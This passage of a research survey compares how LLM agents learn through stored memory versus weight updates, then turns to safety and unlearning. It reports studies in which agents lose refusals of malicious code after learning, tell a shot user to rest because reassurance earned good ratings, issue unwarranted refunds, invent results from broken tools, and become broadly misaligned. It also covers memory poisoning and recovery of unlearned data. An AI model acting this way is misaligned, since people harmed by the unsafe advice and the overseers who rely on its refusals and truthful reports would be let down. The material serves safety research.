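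Leaving the weights unchanged preserves the backbone's existing skills, but the agent can still lose what it gained from memory, because new records change what it retrieves. Zhang and colleagues measured this loss as the share of each round's failures that were tasks the agent had solved before. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share averaged 4.1% with MemRL and 5.1% with MemP. When they turned off MemRL's similarity limit and its common scale for the two scores, MemRL's share rose to 7.3%. They also prove that the values converge over time, but the proof assumes that the mix of tasks never changes, which is true for few real agents. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) found similar forgetting in other memory methods, and it generally increased as updates accumulated.

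Fang and colleagues asked their questions again 20 to 80 sessions later. The delay barely affected text search, while the adapter gradually forgot older facts as it learned new ones. Errors also built up in the weights when the researchers replaced the original model, which guides the training, with the adapter's latest version. Mistakes then carried over from session to session, and recall collapsed late in the history. This resembles error propagation in an agent that learns from its own stored runs.

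### Data and cost per question

Text methods usually need less data than retraining. The lessons for AIME came from 100 problems, while retraining typically took thousands. In the comparison with GEPA, GRPO used 24,000 attempts. An agent can also use a new record immediately after storing it.

The cost per question often runs the other way. Cai and colleagues estimate $0.005 per AIME problem for the retrained 32B model on fully used rented hardware, and $0.02 for DeepSeek with lessons. The extra cost of training would pay for itself after

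(10,000 − 18) / (0.02 − 0.005) ≈ 665,000 problems.

Reaching that point would take more than two months of continuous use at the assumed rate of 400 problems an hour. A service with occasional users might never reach it, and would also pay for idle hardware. Much of the price difference comes from DeepSeek's size, so adding lessons to the smaller model would take even longer to become the more expensive option.

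Long or complicated memories require more computation. *Is One Score Enough?* reports that its most accurate method, a version of ExpeL, used 7.4 times as many tokens as an agent without memory, and that G-Memory used about 13 times as many. Memento read about 26,000 tokens for an easy GAIA task and 121,000 for a hard one, though most of the increase came from tool results. Fang and colleagues' method reads no history when it answers, but it requires a training run after each session and a separate adapter for every user. Fang and colleagues did not measure the full cost of running such a service.

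### Using both

The method in the last row of the HaluMem table combines weights and text. The adapter answers first. The program then searches the text store twice, once with the question and once with the answer, and a model judges whether the records support the answer, contradict it or do neither. If the records don't support the answer, the original model writes a new one from them. For example, if the adapter still named Orbit as Nadia's employer, the search could find her message about Halden.

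This raised the overall score by 6.2 points and improved five of the six question types. But accuracy on false premises fell by about 10 points, so the check sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. The text also helps with the adapter's tendency to invent an answer when the user never mentioned the fact.

Stored cases can also improve training itself. Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use*, use past tool calls to decide what to reward. Their system is called CAST but has no connection with the story-like memory of the same name. It rates how hard each past case was, from H = 0 for one that the untrained model handled correctly up to H = 1. During reinforcement learning, it multiplies the reward for a correct answer by

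1 − (1 − H) × excess length,

with a minimum of zero. An answer 50% longer than expected keeps half its reward on an easy case and 90% on one with H = 0.8. The model therefore learns to think briefly about simple requests without cutting short its work on difficult ones. Other rewards score the function name, the arguments and their types separately, so that the model learns which part of a failed call was wrong. Pang and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 5.85 points and 26% less reasoning text. The trained model no longer needs the cases in its prompt.

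### Which knowledge belongs where

A rough rule follows from the costs. Training is worth considering if

uses before the next change × saving per use > cost of training.

It takes only a few words to state Nadia's employer in a prompt, and her assistant may need that fact a handful of times before she changes jobs, so a training run would save almost nothing. In contrast, an agent needs to write tool calls in the right format at nearly every step, for every user, and the format may stay the same for years. Training the model to do this saves a little on each call, which adds up quickly.

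The choice between storing and retraining also depends on what the model has to learn. One sentence can record a person's new employer, and the model can use it without practice. Skill at competition mathematics consists of many small judgements that are hard to write down as lessons, which may be why retraining helped the Qwen models so much more. Training also works best with many varied examples, which are available for everyday tasks but not for a rare fact.

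Fang and colleagues found that well-trained weights recalled personal facts better than text search did, so this division is not strict. The stronger reason for keeping such facts in text is that weights are hard to audit and correct. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* attributes to this difficulty the use of stores that people can inspect in most deployed agents.

Some skills also depend on facts that change. An agent may file expense claims every day, but if the company revises its forms each month, a model trained on the old forms will fill in the new ones incorrectly. The developer could train the model to complete forms in general and keep the current rules in text.

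## Safety after learning: stored experience and weight updates compared

As agents get better at their tasks, they can also become more willing to carry out harmful requests. Developers train language models to refuse requests such as writing malware, but an agent that learns through memory can start to refuse less often even though its weights stay the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), one coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it had stored any experience and 54.4% afterwards.

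The researchers use "misevolution" for cases where an agent changes itself with unintended and possibly harmful results. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow, and found problems with all four.

### Refusals before and after learning

The coding agent, SE-Agent, repairs software and records strategies from its past attempts. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, it worked through 50 real software bugs in three rounds. The researchers then put its stored strategies into the prompt and gave it 160 requests for malicious code.

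Shao and colleagues tested changes to the weights using models that other teams had already trained. In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding puzzles, solves them and learns from the results by reinforcement learning. SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and trains on tasks that get harder as it improves.

| What changed | Agent and backbone | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
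| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Malicious code refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Malicious code refused | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Safe replies to harmful requests | 70.5% | 63.5% |
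| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Safe replies to harmful requests | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |

Before training, SEAgent refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but after training it edited the video. It also fell for phishing websites far more often, although it became safer in tests involving CAPTCHAs.

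A developer who looked only at task scores would not have noticed any of this, because the scores improved. SE-Agent repaired 30 of 50 bugs with its memory and 23 without it, and the smaller Absolute Zero coding model's score on a mathematics test rose from 54.0% to 72.6%.

The stored strategies may not fully explain the drop in SE-Agent's refusals. The prompt that contained them also told the agent to learn from earlier successful tasks, and the researchers didn't test that instruction without the strategies.

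### Why the two routes can't be ranked

Shao and colleagues tested memory and weight changes on different models with different experience. SE-Agent used a very large model and learned from software repairs, while the Absolute Zero models were much smaller and learned from their own puzzles.

Even on the same test of malicious code, whether memory or retraining looks worse depends on how one measures the loss of refusals. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points in SE-Agent, which uses memory, and by 31 and 28 points in the two retrained models. But the retrained models had refused only about a third of the requests to begin with, so they lost 98% and 85% of their original refusals, compared with 45% for SE-Agent. A fair comparison would need two copies of one model, with one storing a set of runs and the other training on the same runs.

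The study compared memory with workflow changes on one model, Qwen2.5-72B, and judged the workflow changes more harmful. The attack success rate rose by 29 points with the new workflow and 22 with memory, but the refusal rate fell slightly more with memory, by 34 points compared with 31. The starting refusal rates also differed by ten points, so this ranking is uncertain too.

### Repeating what earned good ratings

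An agent can also learn from its memory to please users in ways that harm their interests. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a new request and a memory of three successes and three failures.

In the medical example, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction rating of at least 90 out of 100. One stored record described a user with chest tightness whom the agent had sent to an emergency room. The tightness turned out to be a panic attack, and the user gave a rating of 2. The agent had reassured another user, who had severe back pain and gave a rating of 99. Overall, the memory listed a 99% success rate for reassurance and 1% for recommending emergency care.

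A new user then wrote that he had been shot in the chest and felt he was going to die. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him to rest, breathe deeply and drink enough water, and cited the ratings as its reason. Shao and colleagues point out that such ratings can be biased because patients who suffer serious harm from bad advice often can't leave feedback.

The customer-service agent made a less dangerous mistake of the same kind. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, it issued a full refund, because refunds had earned the best ratings.

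None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without a memory. With a memory, they gave between 14 (GPT-5) and 39 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) unsafe answers out of 40 in a single run. (The paper's main text lists GPT-5 among models that chose badly in more than 60% of cases, but 14 out of 40 is 35%.) Human reviewers agreed with almost all of the safety judgements.

The records clearly affected the answers, but they had been written to favour the wrong action, and real ratings would rarely be so one-sided. The researchers therefore also simulated a customer-service agent that built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Its answers stayed safe until about round 60, when they suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

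This suggests that one well-rated mistake can start a bad habit, although each check used only ten questions. It's also unclear how the simulated customers rated refunds, because the only rating prompt printed for the simulation is about drone sales. Under that prompt, only an agent that lies about the product gets high marks.

Shao and colleagues also gave two models the case bank from Memento and asked them to use tools that didn't work. Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result 22 times out of 30 with the case bank and 19 times without it. GPT-4.1 did so 21 times with it and 18 times without it. These differences are small, but they suggest that examples of completed tasks might make a model less likely to admit failure.

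### Harmless records that lead to harmful actions

Memories of ordinary, successful tasks can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven different models learn from 812 ordinary web tasks, then gave them 100 harmful ones. All seven agents carried out more of the harmful tasks after learning. The share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

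A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so the researchers ran a control with a second memory system. GPT-4o completed 37% of the harmful tasks at first, 51% with stored experience, and 38% when instructions of about the same length replaced the experience. Prompt length is therefore unlikely to explain the increase. But the lengthened instructions included extra clarifications and constraints, which may have made the model more cautious. Records from unrelated tasks would have been a better control.

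Zhao and colleagues argue that the records encourage agents to act because they describe how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Agents that retrieved more records behaved less safely, which is consistent with this explanation.

Part of the increase reflects greater ability rather than less caution. Some records helped the agent produce correctly formatted output, so it could complete harmful tasks that it had previously failed. Reviewers identified this as the main cause in 39% of the cases where Claude became unsafe on household tasks, but in only 9% of those on web tasks.

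*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared two kinds of agent memory, retrieval systems and plain files that the agent reads and writes directly, and found substantially different patterns of risk.

### How narrow training can change a model broadly

Researchers knew retraining was risky before agents with long-term memories became common. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals, though less than harmful data did. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found the same problem in models trained on agent tasks that looked harmless.

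Shao and colleagues found no harmful content in the puzzles and solutions that one Absolute Zero model had used. When they fine-tuned the original model on just the correct solutions, its rate of safe replies fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than reinforcement learning had caused. Checking the training data for harmful content would therefore not have prevented the loss of safety.

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues with showing this for data such as insecure code. In the paper's own test, training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate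 to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this broad change from a simple loss of refusals and describes its cause as unresolved. Leaving the weights unchanged may not prevent it, because *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow examples in the prompt also produced broad misalignment. This matters for agents that reuse their past runs as examples in the prompt.

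Stopping training early is one of several safeguards that work at least partly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually learn the intended task before they become broadly misaligned, so developers can stop after the first happens and before the second. Doing so kept at least 90% of the new skill in five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, and 75% and 87% in the other two. Developers would need to test regularly for misalignment to know when to stop.

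Changing the training schedule seems less promising. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had more success by blocking a particular pattern in the model's internal activity during training. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect.

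Other safeguards can hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three: mixing in harmless data, adding safety training afterwards, and including instructions during training that ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model links the two. All three could make a model pass standard tests, but when a prompt resembled the original bad data, the model could still behave as badly as one without the safeguard.

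*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing harmful actions from an agent's training data did not prevent the loss of safety either. The trained models kept their scores on a standard knowledge test, which again shows that capability tests can miss such a loss.

### Inspecting and reversing what an agent has learned

An agent's records are readable text, unlike its weights, so a developer can easily find one that recommends reassurance for a gunshot wound. Inspection helps less when every record looks harmless, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Outsiders can also plant false records in an agent's memory, so developers should check each record's source as well as its content.

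Developers also need to test an agent's behaviour as it changes, whether the agent learns through memory or weights. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change, testing its safety before it takes effect, and keeping a version of the agent known to be safe. They didn't test this procedure, but the sudden change in the customer-service agent suggests that a single test before launch isn't enough.

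Developers can return to an earlier version fairly easily whether the agent learned through stored memory or weight updates. If they remove SE-Agent's whole memory and the instruction to use it, they get back the original model and its 99.4% refusal rate, but lose the improvement in software repair. Restoring an old copy of the weights has the same drawback. Neither step can recover a refund the agent has already paid.

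Removing one lesson is harder, because deleting a record does not undo its effects on later records. Deleting the record of the unreasonable refund, for example, would leave the records of any well-rated refunds that followed it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes repairing all the records derived from a withdrawn one. The program has to repair them in the right order, because a record may depend on others that also need correction, and some repairs may fail.

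The number of people a bad lesson affects depends mainly on how many share the memory or weights that store it. A memory kept for one user affects only that user, but an agent that uses one memory for all of a company's customers could repeat the refund mistake with each of them. New weights usually affect everyone who uses the model, unless each user has a separate adapter. Shao and colleagues didn't measure how far harmful changes spread between users.

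### Deleting a user's information on request

Deleting a user's message can leave exact copies of its content in derived records. In an experiment by Ameur and colleagues, a small model had copied 14 of 35 planted secrets word for word into such records. Commercial services can have a similar problem on a larger scale. According to *Always-On Agents*, ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chats, files and data in connected apps separately.

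*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) compares deleting only the original record with also deleting every summary based on it and rebuilding those summaries from the remaining sources. Rebuilding avoids a problem described in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026), where deleting everything derived from a record also destroys information that came from elsewhere. But it works only if the system has kept a complete list of each summary's sources, and the benchmark assumes that it has.

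Developers can use machine unlearning on information in a model's weights. This changes the model so that it no longer reproduces particular data, but the data may still be recoverable. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering supposedly forgotten private information from the scores a model assigns to possible next words, without further training.

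Forgotten information can return by accident when developers store a model's weights less precisely, as they often do to save space. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods and found that reducing the weights to 4 bits brought back forgotten content, while reducing them to 8 bits did no harm. None of the methods produced a model that forgot strongly, stayed useful and withstood this compression.

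*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) explains why rounding a model's weights to 4-bit values can undo unlearning. In one model with 8 billion parameters, unlearning typically changes each weight by about 0.000001, but the 4-bit values are about 0.00084 apart, so each weight usually rounds to the same value as it did before unlearning. The paper proposes making fewer but larger changes that survive the rounding.

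On current evidence, deletion is easier to verify in a text memory than in weights, especially with the encryption method of Ameur and colleagues. If an agent stores information in both, developers have to remove it from both. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that testing the model alone can't show that the information is gone from its external memory.

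### What the remedies cost in task success

The simplest way to reduce the safety risks of memory is to instruct the agent to treat stored records as references and decide independently. With this instruction and a reminder about safety, SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the rate of successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases based on user ratings, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

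SE-Agent still repaired 60% of the software bugs, so the instruction didn't measurably reduce its performance on that small test. But the instruction restored only 20 of the 72 refusals that the agent had lost. It's worth including because it has almost no downside, but it isn't enough for an agent that can do serious damage.

Storing examples of refusals has a stronger effect on safety but makes the agent less useful. Zhao and colleagues had agents learn from harmless tasks and 50 harmful ones. When the memory included refusals of the harmful tasks, learning no longer made GPT-4o much less safe, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. Storing the reason for each refusal might help the agent tell when the refusal applies, but the study didn't test this.

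*MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that letting the agent correct its memory and look up outside information when unsure works better than safety instructions alone. This should work best for factual errors. It seems less likely to help when all the records are accurate and the problem is that none shows a refusal.

Shao and colleagues tried further safety training on retrained models, using 1,000 pairs of answers. It raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe replies from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to the original model's 64.0%. They didn't report whether it reduced the model's performance in coding or mathematics.

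*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* describes PING, a remedy that needs no further training. PING adds a short text to the start of the agent's response, which makes the model more likely to refuse harmful tasks. Developers who use it should measure how often the agent refuses harmless requests, since that was the main drawback of storing refusals in memory.
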